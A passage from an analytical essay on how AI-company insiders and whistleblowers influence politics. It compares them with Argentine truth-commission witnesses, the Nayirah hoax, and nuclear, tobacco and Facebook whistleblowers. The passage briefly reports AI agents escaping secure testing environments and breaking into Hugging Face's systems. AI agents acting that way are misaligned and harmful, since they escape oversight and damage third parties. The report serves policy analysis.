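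The companies have an even stronger interest in denying these claims, and they hold most of the records. Microsoft's denial about India was false. Altman's statement that he had not known about the exit terms is hard to reconcile with the documents he signed. OpenAI's technical report on the break-in is much more credible than either, partly because it was so embarrassing to publish. Companies sometimes have good reasons not to discuss an accusation, such as an employee's privacy or an unfixed security flaw. But when a company could check its own files and responds to a specific claim only by describing its commitment to safety, readers have a mild reason to believe the claim.

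## Insiders compared with victims and with earlier industry whistleblowers

Human rights campaigns have used victims' testimony to expose governments and sometimes to help convict their leaders. AI insiders can also reveal what a powerful organisation keeps hidden. Unlike victims, who describe harm they have suffered, most AI insiders warn of harm that has not happened yet. They are more similar to former employees of nuclear, tobacco and social media companies, whose accounts had the most effect when documents supported them.

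### How Argentina's commission checked its witnesses

Argentina's military rulers kidnapped and killed thousands of people between 1976 and 1983, and denied it. In December 1983 the newly elected president, Raúl Alfonsín, set up a National Commission on the Disappeared (CONADEP) under the novelist Ernesto Sábato. It delivered its report nine months later, and the published version, CONADEP's *Nunca más* (1984), or "Never Again", went through four editions in two months.

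The commission's case did not depend on any single witness. Memoria Abierta, an Argentine human rights archive, reports that rights groups gave the commission their records and that the commission travelled around the country to interview survivors and relatives. It then inspected many of the places they described. Captors had kept many prisoners blindfolded, but survivors could often remember a staircase or a sound, and investigators could check these details against the building. The commission identified about 340 secret detention centres this way. According to an encyclopedia entry, *Argentina, Truth Commissions*, the commission consulted more than 50,000 pages of evidence.

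The commission documented 8,960 disappearances. It thought the real number was between 10,000 and 30,000 because many families were afraid to come forward, according to the United States Institute of Peace's *Truth Commission*. It kept the documented cases separate from its estimate, so anyone who doubted the estimate still had to explain the 8,960 documented cases.

Crenzel (2010), in *Políticas de la memoria en Argentina*, calls the report key evidence in the trial of the military leaders and a model for later truth commissions in Latin America. The prosecutors chose about 700 of the best-supported cases, and in December 1985 the court convicted five of the nine commanders on trial. Defence lawyers could question the witnesses, so by the verdict the testimony had passed two separate rounds of checking.

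The commission also interviewed members of the armed forces and police. Human rights investigators need such insiders when no victim is left to testify. For example, the regime threw many prisoners from aircraft into the sea, and in 1995 a retired naval officer, Adolfo Scilingo, publicly described taking part in two of these flights. AI researchers have done nothing comparable, but as witnesses they are more like Scilingo than a survivor, because they know what happened from working for the organisation.

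### The Nayirah testimony

On 10 October 1990, two months after Iraq invaded Kuwait, a 15-year-old girl named Nayirah told the US Congressional Human Rights Caucus that she had seen Iraqi soldiers in a Kuwaiti hospital take 15 babies out of incubators and leave them "on the cold floor to die". The organisers withheld her surname, supposedly to protect her family. In January 1992 the journalist John MacArthur revealed that she was the daughter of Kuwait's ambassador to the United States. After the war, human rights investigators found no reliable evidence for her story.

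Hill & Knowlton, a public relations firm, had promoted Nayirah's account on behalf of Citizens for a Free Kuwait. Rampton, in PR Watch, quotes a trade newsletter that called the group a front for exiled royals and said that a member of the firm's staff had coached her. MERIP (1992), a research group on the Middle East, reported that the firm had apparently tested various atrocity stories on focus groups and concluded that this one would move Americans most. Hill & Knowlton denied wrongdoing.

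Amnesty International seemed to corroborate the story in December 1990, when it reported that more than 300 premature babies had died. The *Los Angeles Times* (1991) traced this claim to an unnamed Red Crescent doctor, who said that 312 had died and that he had buried 72 himself. Amnesty also quoted the girl's testimony, so its report relied heavily on two witnesses whom outsiders could not identify or question. Most readers would still have taken Amnesty's endorsement as independent confirmation. President George H. W. Bush repeated the charge at least six times in the month before the bombing of Iraq began, according to the *London Review of Books*. The *Los Angeles Times* article that challenged it appeared on 17 January 1991, just as the bombing started. Amnesty withdrew the claim that spring.

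The caucus was an informal group of members of Congress, not a committee, so Nayirah was not under oath. Nobody established who she was before her story spread. As the *Los Angeles Times* pointed out, her false story gave people a reason to doubt the thousands of true examples of Iraqi brutality.

Jacob Coxon's case only slightly resembles Nayirah's, even if a public relations firm booked his interviews, as Pirate Wires alleged. Professional publicity didn't make Nayirah's story false, and Coxon gave his real name, so reporters could check where he had worked and his colleagues could say whether they agreed. The danger is greater when campaigners present an anonymous employee with a dramatic story that only one person can confirm. Anyone publishing such an account should first check the speaker's identity, job and connections, even if readers never learn the name.

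### Where insiders differ from victims

A torture survivor may misremember a date, but she is the best authority on what was done to her. AI insiders have that authority about a meeting they attended or a test they ran, but not about a catastrophe they predict. This difference also affects what a campaign can ask for. Testimony about past abuse can support a trial or compensation because it identifies a wrongdoer. A forecast can only support prevention, which usually means placing burdens on companies that have not yet caused the harm the insider fears.

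Audiences also judge victims and insiders differently. The political scientists Michele Leiby and Matthew Krain report in an article for OpenGlobalRights that the way a campaign tells a victim's story affects how vulnerable and innocent the victim seems, and that these impressions determine whether people recognise an abuse and act to stop it. A researcher who earned a fortune building the technology seems neither vulnerable nor innocent. Coxon spent three years making models more capable, and a listener may reasonably wonder why he did not stop sooner.

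Complicit insiders are better informed because they took part in the work. Someone who has never worked on frontier models can't describe how Anthropic's staff review code. Admitting to having taken part also goes against the speaker's interest, which makes the account more believable. Insiders therefore do better to explain exactly what they did than to present themselves as victims of their employers, except when the complaint is about retaliation. Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang would be victims in the ordinary sense if OpenAI dismissed them for raising concerns, but the loss of their jobs would be only indirect evidence of the danger of AI.

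The number of witnesses matters even more. The Argentine commission had thousands of statements from people who had mostly never met, so it could show that kidnappings followed the same pattern across the country even if one witness had lied. July's joint letter had more than a thousand signatures, but few signers described anything they had seen, so the signatures were evidence of a shared opinion. The nearest AI equivalent is probably the accounts of Superalignment's shortage of computing power, but these came from only several people who had worked on or near one team, so an error by two or three of them would matter.

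Victims of a violent government also risk far more by speaking than AI insiders do. Jorge Julio López, who had survived secret detention in Argentina, vanished in September 2006, 23 years after the dictatorship ended, after testifying against a former police chief. AI insiders mostly risk money, friendships and careers, though some of the whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's study of other industries received death threats. Even the equity Daniel Kokotajlo was prepared to give up is a much smaller sacrifice than López's, and most people who leave an AI company can find another well-paid job.

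### What experiments suggest about persuasion

No published experiment appears to have tested whether AI insiders persuade people better than other speakers. Research on human rights campaigns gives some reason to expect personal accounts to work. McEntire, Leiby and Krain (2015), in *Human Rights Organizations as Agents of Change*, randomly assigned people to see either no campaign material or one of three campaigns against sleep deprivation in interrogations. One gave information, another told a personal story and the third aimed to motivate people to act. All three were better at winning agreement than at getting people to act. The personal story worked most consistently. People who saw it felt better informed, reacted more emotionally and were more likely to reject the practice and join a campaign against it.

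In a second experiment, McEntire, Leiby and Krain found that campaigns with several kinds of appeal did neither better nor worse than a single personal story (*How combining framing strategies affects human rights micromobilization*). This suggests that AI campaigners can add documents and figures to an insider's account without weakening its effect. However, both experiments used stories of suffering, and an engineer's story of becoming alarmed may work differently.

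The advantage that campaigners often expect a named individual to have over a statistic is small on average. *The identifiable victim effect* (Lee and Feeley, 2016) pooled 41 studies and found a correlation of only 0.05. If half of all participants donated, that would mean roughly 52.5 percent of those who read about an identified victim gave, compared with 47.5 percent of those who read about anonymous victims. The effect was reliable mainly in particular conditions, such as an appeal for money with a photograph of a poor child who was not to blame for their need, and hardly any of these conditions apply to an AI researcher.

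Even that small effect may not be real. In *Revisiting the impact of singularity on the Identified Victim Effect* (2024), Majumder, Tai and colleagues repeated a well-known experiment with about 2,000 Americans. They asked participants how much of $5 they would give to help either one sick child or a group of eight, with or without names and pictures. They found no effect from either the number of children or the identifying details. They also cite a reanalysis of Lee and Feeley's data that cut the correlation to 0.002 after correcting for journals' preference for positive results. An insider's name is therefore valuable mostly because reporters can check it, which they could not do with Nayirah's.

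The research on speakers who argue against their expected interests is more relevant. In 1978 Alice Eagly, Wendy Wood and Shelly Chaiken gave people a speech by a candidate for mayor of a small town whose main employer was polluting a river. The speech always supported the environment. Some participants learned that the candidate had worked with industry, and others that he had worked with environmentalists. Separately, some learned that his audience was the company's workers, and others that it was environmentalists and businesspeople who depended on tourism. Wood (1978) explains in *Generality of the causal inference mediation of opinion change* that the speech was more persuasive when it went against the candidate's background or his audience's views.

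The two kinds of bias affected people's view of the candidate differently. When he told an audience what it wanted to hear, people thought he was insincere. When he said what his background would predict, they thought he meant it but saw the world in a distorted way. The same distinction applies to the argument over Coxon. Anyone who sees him as an Anthropic engineer will be struck that he is warning against his own industry. Anyone who has read about his links to effective altruism will find the warning predictable and can dismiss it without calling him a liar, which helps explain his critics' interest in his past.

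Wood also expected that people would discount a message very far from their own views, whoever delivered it. If so, an unexpected speaker would add much less credibility to a warning of extinction than to a complaint about skipped tests. Later research found that "reluctant" witnesses, who testify against their own interests, were more persuasive than biased witnesses but no more persuasive than neutral ones. An independent evaluator with the same evidence as a defector might therefore persuade the public just as well, but evaluators seldom have that evidence.

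Testifying to a legislature probably does little to make a witness more persuasive to the public. *The Limited Effects of Testimony on Political Persuasion* (Nyhan 2010) reports a series of experiments in which some people were told that a claim came from testimony and others that it came from another source, such as a press release. In a telephone survey of 514 Americans covering four issues, including Social Security and the Iraq war, describing a claim as congressional testimony made almost no difference to its persuasiveness. For Social Security, the estimated effect was slightly negative (−0.11 on the scale of Nyhan's statistical model, with a 90 percent interval from −0.33 to 0.10). Most of the speakers in that survey were politicians, and an insider might do better. But the main benefits of a hearing are that members can ask questions and that lying is risky, and neither depends on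 persuading the public.

The closest thing to a test with AI is Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), in which focus groups of conservative and liberal men and women used dials to record their reactions as they heard messages about AI risk. In late July, the script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, which liberals found fairly convincing but conservatives did not. In August, the researchers replaced the warnings with an account of the Hugging Face break-in, which few participants had heard about. Engagious reports that the story had a "sizable persuasive effect" and made future dangers seem much less like scaremongering.

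This is weak evidence about insiders. Engagious gave no figures, changed other parts of the script between rounds and had no control group. Musk, Altman and Amodei also run AI companies, so listeners could suspect them of marketing, which is a less plausible motive for someone who has just resigned. The result still suggests that an event can convince people who distrust every available expert. Participants in the first round also supported all six proposed policies, such as government testing of AI systems, whether or not they feared a catastrophe, so a campaign may not need anyone to vouch for the risk of extinction to win support for rules.

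### Nuclear, tobacco and Facebook insiders

On 2 February 1976, Dale Bridenbaugh, Richard Hubbard and Gregory Minor resigned together from General Electric's nuclear division in California. They had worked there for more than 50 years combined, and said nuclear power was too dangerous to continue. They testified to Congress that month and then campaigned for Proposition 15, a California ballot measure that would have restricted nuclear plants.

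The three engineers are probably the best precedent for Coxon and Kokotajlo. They were experts who gave up good careers to warn about accidents that had mostly not happened. Opponents pointed out that they belonged to the Creative Initiative Foundation, a spiritual movement whose members were campaigning for Proposition 15, much as critics now point to effective altruism. Californians rejected the proposition by about two to one in June 1976. But days before the vote, the state passed a milder law that banned new nuclear plants until the federal government approved a way to dispose of their waste. California has approved no new plant since. The resignations added to the pressure for that law, but so did the ballot campaign, and legislators also wanted to prevent a stricter one.

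Later accidents only partly settled whether the engineers were right. Bridenbaugh had worked on safety problems with General Electric's Mark I containment, the structure meant to keep radiation in after an accident. In 2011, 35 years after the engineers' warnings, reactors with this design failed at Fukushima in Japan. But that disaster began when a tsunami cut off the plant's power, which was not the problem he had been studying.

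Jeffrey Wigand, head of research at the tobacco company Brown & Williamson until it fired him in 1993, had a harder time and a bigger effect. He said the company manipulated the nicotine in cigarettes and knew nicotine was addictive, which its chief executive had denied to Congress. CBS recorded an interview with him in 1995 but at first held it back because it feared the company would sue the network for encouraging him to break his confidentiality agreement. The company sued Wigand and gave reporters a 500-page dossier attacking his character. The Wall Street Journal investigated and found little support for many of the most serious charges.

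By then, company documents supported Wigand's main claim, so it no longer depended on his honesty. Merrell Williams, who worked for a law firm that represented Brown & Williamson, had secretly copied thousands of pages of the company's files, and researchers published an analysis of them in 1995. In a 1963 memo, the company's top lawyer described its business as selling nicotine, "an addictive drug". Wigand could explain what such papers meant and how the laboratory worked. In 1998 the tobacco companies agreed to pay 46 states about $206 billion over 25 years.

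Most of that was due to factors other than Wigand. The states were suing over the cost of treating sick smokers, and decades of medical research had already linked smoking to cancer. The campaign against catastrophic AI risk has insiders and a few documents, but it lacks the victims and science that the tobacco campaign also had.

Frances Haugen, a product manager at Facebook, copied tens of thousands of pages of internal research and discussion before leaving in 2021. She gave them to the Securities and Exchange Commission, Congress and The Wall Street Journal, and then testified to the Senate. In one much-quoted slide, Facebook's own researchers had written that Instagram made body image issues worse for one in three teenage girls.

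The documents also let people correct the story. Facebook pointed out that the figure applied only to girls who already had such problems, and that on most other issues more of the struggling teenagers said Instagram helped than said it hurt. Critics replied that Facebook should have already published the research. This argument would have been impossible if the evidence had been a private conversation that only Haugen remembered. Haugen also had help from lawyers and a public relations firm, but this did her little damage because readers could judge the slides for themselves.

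Haugen's disclosures had mixed results. Facebook paused its plans for a children's version of Instagram before she revealed her name, and more than 40 states sued its parent company, Meta, in 2023. Despite good evidence and a sympathetic audience, Congress did not pass a children's online safety law within three years. A bill passed the Senate 91 to 3 in 2024, but the House let it lapse.

Documents have helped AI insiders in the same way. The claims about OpenAI's exit terms and its weak monitoring are among the best established because reporters saw the contracts and emails. AI researchers probably can't disclose documents on the scale Haugen did, though, because their employers watch for leaks more closely and a large collection of internal files could reveal how to build or steal a model. It is safer for them to keep dated notes of their concerns, without technical secrets, and to tell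 an official with legal powers exactly which company records to demand.

### People already harmed by AI

The closest counterparts to human rights victims are people whom AI has already harmed. In September 2025 a Senate subcommittee heard from Matthew Raine and Megan Garcia, whose teenage sons had died by suicide after long conversations with chatbots. Like relatives of the disappeared in Argentina, they were speaking for someone who could not. They also had saved transcripts of the chatbots' replies. OpenAI denies responsibility for the death of Raine's son, and transcripts can't show what would have happened without the chatbot, but they show what it wrote, which is more than most insiders can offer. People whose faces appear in fake sexual images, such as the British politician Jess Asato, have equally direct evidence.

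These witnesses are well suited to a campaign for age limits, safer chatbots or a ban on such images, but they have no special knowledge of the danger that worries most of the insiders, which is that people will lose control of AI. A campaign that used a grieving parent's story as proof of that risk would be exploiting the parent. The two kinds of witness can still support some of the same laws, such as a duty to report serious incidents, if each speaks about what they know.

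Hugging Face is the closest thing so far to a victim of loss of control itself. It could describe July's break-in from its own records, without depending on a former OpenAI employee's memory or forecast. A company attracts much less sympathy than a bereaved family, but the story still alarmed Engagious' focus groups.

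## What insider testimony has changed in politics

AI insiders have changed what politicians talk about far more than they have changed the law. Within three days of Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026, dozens of members of Congress had called for urgent action. By early December, Congress did not appear to have passed any law on the danger he described. The clearest results of insider testimony came earlier and were smaller. OpenAI withdrew its terms for departing employees in 2024, and California gave some AI employees whistleblower protection in 2025.

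### How to judge influence

Testimony can win attention, change how a company behaves, prompt a legislator to write a bill, or contribute to a law in force. Success at one of these levels says little about the next. Three kinds of evidence can connect testimony to a result:

- **Statements.** A lawmaker may say that an insider prompted them to act, though politicians also like to attach existing plans to whatever is in the news.
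- **Wording.** A bill or policy may contain a demand or phrase that insiders used first. This is harder to explain away.
- **Timing.** The result may follow soon after the testimony, which is weak evidence by itself.

California Governor Newsom signed two AI safety bills on 9 September 2026, the day after Coxon's posts, but Coxon could have had very little to do with them because the legislature had already passed both. One bill provides for independent organisations to assess new frontier models and the other for a register of AI auditors, according to LaCasse in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*.

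| Case | Furthest level reached | Best evidence of a link | Main rival explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's exit terms, 2024 | Company conduct | OpenAI released most former staff within a week of the first press report | Leaked documents mattered more than testimony |
| "Right to Warn" letter and SB 53 | Law in force | SB 53 contains weaker versions of some of the letter's demands | California was already considering SB 1047 |
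| OpenAI's insiders and the federal whistleblower bill | Bill introduced | Chuck Grassley took up their complaint, then sponsored the bill | Grassley has promoted whistleblower laws for decades |
| Coxon and the Senate safety bill | Bill in draft | People who knew about the talks credited the resignation | Earlier negotiations, and the AI break-ins |
| Executives' calls for a slowdown | Company statements | Anthropic's chief executive used the insiders' term "pacing" | The break-ins, and the executives' own fears |
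| Sanders's proposed pause | Bill announced | He announced it within three days of Coxon's posts | He already wanted to halt data centre construction |
| White House accord | Voluntary promises by companies | Timing only | The White House was working on a voluntary framework in August |

### The Senate bill

In September, Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, negotiated an AI safety bill with John Thune, the Republican majority leader, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, reported for Semafor on 10 September that senators might introduce the bill the following week. According to LaCasse, Gold's sources said that Coxon's resignation had largely motivated it. No other insider has as direct a claim to have influenced federal AI safety legislation.

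The senators did not publish a text that month. What is known of the contents comes mainly from aides and lobbyists who spoke to Reuters, whose reporting appears in Ya Libnan's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) and Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. The draft had four main parts:

- Developers of the most capable models would have a duty of care, meaning that they would have to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks.
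- The commerce secretary could ask developers to prove that they were taking reasonable steps, and could send government auditors to test their products.
- The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court.
- States could no longer enforce their own laws on certain risks from AI models.

The override of state laws might leave some insiders worse off. If Congress stopped California from enforcing SB 53's rule that large developers must follow their own safety frameworks, employees would have fewer legal violations to report. It is unclear which state laws the senators meant to override, and the Reuters report does not mention any federal whistleblower protection that would make up for the loss.

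Coxon probably sped up this bill rather than starting it. He posted on the evening of 8 September, and Semafor's report appeared before dawn on 10 September, which was hardly enough time for three senators to conceive such a bill. Stan reports that Cruz had cancelled a committee session planned for before the August recess, apparently on AI legislation, because he wanted to focus on child safety.

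Cruz also had his own reason to want a federal law. He had spent much of the previous year trying to stop states from regulating AI, and lost that fight by 99 votes to 1, according to The News International. In June, Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) had already described a House draft that paired federal safety rules with an override of state laws.

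The draft's subject doesn't match Coxon's warning very well. He feared that people would lose control of AI systems, whereas Cruz wrote on X that he was working with Klobuchar and Thune on biological and nuclear threats. Gold's sources also had an incentive to connect the bill to the week's biggest story, because they thought it was the only realistic chance of passing AI safety legislation before the midterm elections. Their claim still deserves some weight, because they were in a position to know why the senators were suddenly in a hurry.

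The urgency did not last. *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) reported on 11 September that senators disagreed about how far AI safety legislation should go. Maria Cantwell, the Commerce Committee's senior Democrat, had posted her concerns on X. On 14 September President Trump said that existing powers were adequate, which suggested he would not sign a new law anyway.

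Two days later, Everett and Gold (2026) wrote in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* that the chance to act before the midterms had almost gone. John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, told them that passing an AI bill by then "would be impossible". By 29 September the talks had stalled, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*. Cruz said he was frustrated and that any committee vote would have to wait for the lame-duck session between the election and the new Congress.

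The three senators do not appear to have introduced the bill by early December. If Congress does not pass it before January, they will have to start again in a Congress that Democrats control, where Cantwell may chair the Commerce Committee. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) reported that she was not involved in Thune's negotiations and had published her own six-point framework that includes federal safety standards, continuous testing by government and outside groups, and independent audits.

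### The resignation and the break-ins

Politicians who called for action in September were responding both to Coxon's warning, which senior colleagues had endorsed, and to the series of break-ins by AI agents that OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies had disclosed since July.

Many lawmakers made statements in direct response to the warning. Solender (2026), in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, counted dozens of members, mostly Democrats, who had called for urgent action since Coxon's posts. Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, wanted a special session of Congress on AI. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, responded by promoting his existing bill to require a "kill switch" that lets a person shut an AI system down. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that several new bipartisan efforts began within a week.

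Lawmakers' more formal documents mostly cite the break-ins. Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, who held the 2024 hearing with former OpenAI staff, asked Senate leaders for a vote on their year-old bill to create a federal programme that would evaluate AI systems. They wrote that "rogue AI agent swarms" had removed any lingering doubt about the threat to computer networks. Hawley also sent OpenAI 16 questions about the attack on Hugging Face. Cantwell's framework calls for standards that deal with agents "escaping secure testing environments", as OpenAI's agents did in July.

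The timing suggests that the resignation prompted the rush, since Congress had already known about the Hugging Face attack for over a month. But members were in recess for most of August, so some of the reaction to the break-ins would probably have come in September even if Coxon had said nothing. Greg Casar and other House members had already written to OpenAI and Anthropic on 10 August about the companies' security incidents.

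OpenAI's lobbying also makes the political effect of insider testimony harder to judge. On 9 September the company emailed congressional offices to urge them to pass "foundational AI safety legislation", LaCasse reports. Greg Landsman, an Ohio Democrat, cited the companies' support rather than an insider's fears, telling Solender that regulating AI was straightforward because everyone wanted it, "including the industry".

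Most likely, Coxon got politicians to speak up that week, while the break-ins had more influence on what they proposed. It is much easier for a legislator to write a rule about agents that escape from tests than one about a forecast of extinction. Without the break-ins, Coxon's resignation might have had as little effect in Congress as Mrinank Sharma's seems to have had in February.

### The executives' calls for a slowdown

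Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development on 12 September, four days after Coxon resigned. Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk backed the call, and AI-related shares fell around the world on 14 September. Amodei said publicly that he mostly agreed with Coxon, so the resignation probably affected at least when he spoke and how bluntly.

But the executives had been moving in this direction since at least June, when Anthropic called for a coordinated way to pause AI development. On 9 September OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, set out a strategy that included global standards "even if that means slowing the advancement of model capabilities". Given OpenAI's size, it had probably been working on that strategy for some time.

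There is better evidence for the influence of employees who had not resigned. In his September essay, Amodei adopted Jasmine Wang's term "pacing" from the employees' July letter. The word also suited him because it let him ask for restraint without promising to stop training models.

Companies that have called for a slowdown could show that they meant it by delaying a model they would otherwise have released, or by supporting a specific bill that restricts them. The closest example is OpenAI's decision in October to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, but the company did this because the model had failed its safety tests, so insiders' public warnings may have had no part in it.

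### Sanders's pause

Within three days of Coxon's posts, Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont, said that he and Casar would soon introduce legislation "to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence altogether". Coxon had suggested a temporary ban on making models more capable, and this proposal is much closer to that than the Cruz bill is.

Coxon probably gave Sanders and Casar a good moment to announce something they already favoured. Sanders had called for a national moratorium on new data centres in December 2025, and Casar had been pressing the companies about the break-ins since August. Their proposal had little chance of passing a Congress whose Republican leaders opposed much milder rules. Solender reports that the House speaker, Mike Johnson, warned against burdensome regulation that would "smother American innovation".

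The new Democratic majority may be more receptive to part of the idea. On 19 November John Hickenlooper, a Democratic senator from Colorado, wrote to the party's Senate leaders that Congress should consider banning recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors (Office of Senator Hickenlooper (2026)). The July letter and OpenAI's chief scientist had both warned about AI that automates AI research, so the insiders may have helped make this a political issue. But Hickenlooper's letter credits only "AI experts", and many experts outside the companies have given the same warning for years.

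### The White House accord

On 14 September Trump wrote that the idea of AI taking over the world was "a HOAX". Fifteen days later, he and leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, whose voluntary commitments include outside evaluation. Reuters reported in December that six companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year.

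The accord may well have followed from the White House's earlier work on a voluntary framework for AI. The White House had shared an outline of the framework with several technology companies in August, according to LaCasse, and before Coxon resigned, more than two dozen advocates from the left and right were already asking the administration to publish it. The accord could also be read as a concession to the alarm Coxon had raised, because Trump seems to have changed his tone quickly and no other event that month had put as much pressure on him to do something about AI.

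The accord also gave opponents of legislation an alternative to offer. Trump signed it the day Semafor reported that the Senate talks had stalled, so it can't have caused the stalemate, but a senator who doubted the need for a law could now say that the companies had agreed to outside checks. Those checks could still be valuable if the auditors are independent and free to publish what they find. A company that breaks a voluntary promise faces bad publicity but usually no fine, and the insiders have argued since 2024 that publicity alone is not enough.

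### From the "Right to Warn" letter to SB 53

SB 53 is the strongest example of insiders contributing to a law now in force. Newsom signed it less than 16 months after the "Right to Warn" letter. In between, the experts he convened after vetoing SB 1047 discussed protecting employees who report dangers that don't break the law, as the letter had asked.

The contents of SB 53 are better evidence of whether the letter influenced it than the timing is. The law protects some reports of dangers that break no law and requires an anonymous internal channel. Both provisions resemble demands in the letter but are narrower. The legislature left out the signers' most controversial demand, protection for employees who go public.

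The main rival explanation is that California was already moving toward protecting AI whistleblowers before the letter. State senator Scott Wiener had introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, and the state Senate had passed it before the letter appeared. Protection for employees seems to have been part of the bill from an early stage. SB 53's key phrase, "specific and substantial danger", also resembles the language of older whistleblower laws and does not come from the letter. The signers probably did more to keep the issue on the agenda after the veto than to put it there. OpenAI's exit terms helped by giving legislators a documented example of how a company could silence its staff.

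The link from OpenAI's insiders to the federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act is fairly direct. Grassley questioned Altman about OpenAI's contracts less than a year before introducing the bill, which addresses the insiders' complaint by banning contracts that waive employees' rights. Grassley has championed whistleblowers since the 1980s and might have sponsored an AI bill eventually, but OpenAI's contracts gave him a reason to do so then.

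### Polls and the midterm elections

American voters were worried about AI long before September 2026. In a Pew survey from June 2025, half of adults said they were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI, and only 10 percent were more excited than concerned. In a Gallup survey that spring, 80 percent wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if this slowed development. Lichtenberg noted that by early 2026, polls suggested most people had also turned against data centres.

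Support for safety rules was already at 80 percent, so Coxon could not have raised it by much. He might have made the issue matter more to people who already agreed, which is probably more important for legislators. Measuring that would require a poll that asked similar groups the same questions in August and October. Even then, it would be hard to separate the effect of the resignation from the effects of the executives' calls, the break-ins and the election campaign.

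Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. In his letter, Hickenlooper named AI safety, affordability and accountability as the three priorities on which the party should prove itself before the next presidential election. He was a senator making a case to his own leaders, so the letter is good evidence of what ambitious Democrats now think is worth saying, but not of why people voted for them. Transformer, an AI policy publication, judged that AI did not seem to have decided votes outside some local races and ballot measures, but that campaign groups in favour of AI safety had done well and the industry's groups had done badly.

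Voters' more immediate worries were probably jobs and electricity bills. News From The States' *'Dumbfounds us all'* (2026) reported in late September that the only AI measure Congress could plausibly pass before the election was a fairly weak one about the cost of electricity. Hickenlooper, too, mentioned entry-level jobs, energy bills and farmers' water before catastrophe. People could raise these complaints without testimony from insiders at frontier AI companies.

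A new committee may be the most lasting effect of September's alarm in Congress. Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator from Arizona, proposed a bipartisan select committee on AI that week, and Lieu had privately suggested one to House Democrats. Hickenlooper repeated the idea in November, when Senate Democrats were debating how to set rules quickly in the next Congress, according to Associated Press' *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* (2026). A committee with expert staff and the power to subpoena records could find out whether the insiders' claims are true, which most hearings so far have not done.

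### Effects outside the United States

The insiders' influence on other countries' laws is much harder to find. EU governments and the European Parliament had approved the AI Act, the most important binding AI law outside the United States, before the "Right to Warn" letter appeared. The insiders mostly criticised American companies to American audiences, and made their main requests to American legislators.

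Insiders have called for international limits since their joint letter of July 2026, and Lehane's September strategy also proposed global standards. These requests depend on the US government, which was not inclined to grant them. In his post on 14 September, Trump said that China's president, Xi Jinping, had just announced that China would do nothing to stand in the way of AI. Whether or not this was accurate, the belief that China will not slow down is a powerful argument against slowing down in the US. American engineers can say little from personal experience about whether China will slow down. Testimony from a Chinese researcher about similar fears inside a Chinese AI company might do more for an international agreement than another resignation in San Francisco.

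### Unwanted effects

Companies may respond to public warnings by telling their staff less. If only a few people see the results of a dangerous test, fewer can report them, and anyone who does is easier to identify. In September, OpenAI asked to see three safety researchers' phones in connection with an article published a week before Coxon resigned. The request is evidence of how OpenAI responds to leaks of technical information, not of a reaction to Coxon, who had revealed no technical secrets.

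Employers could also become wary of hiring people who already worry about AI. Goertzel guessed that Coxon took his jobs to change the companies from inside, and a manager who believed this might keep applicants with similar backgrounds away from sensitive work. This would be hard to detect from outside, and it would leave companies with fewer people inclined to notice problems. Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks endorsed Coxon's warning and kept their jobs at Anthropic, which suggests that at least one company had not reacted this way by the autumn.

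Repeated warnings could eventually bore the public or make insiders look foolish. There is little sign of general fatigue so far, since Coxon's warning reached far more people than any earlier one. But a senior House Democrat told Solender anonymously that Coxon was wrong and that people who make such extreme predictions usually undermine their own credibility. Coxon had said that people building AI think it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. If 2030 arrives without a catastrophe, opponents of regulation will quote that sentence, even though it described a possibility and new safeguards might have helped prevent it. Insiders who report a skipped test or an ignored alarm do not run this risk, because they are describing something that has already happened.
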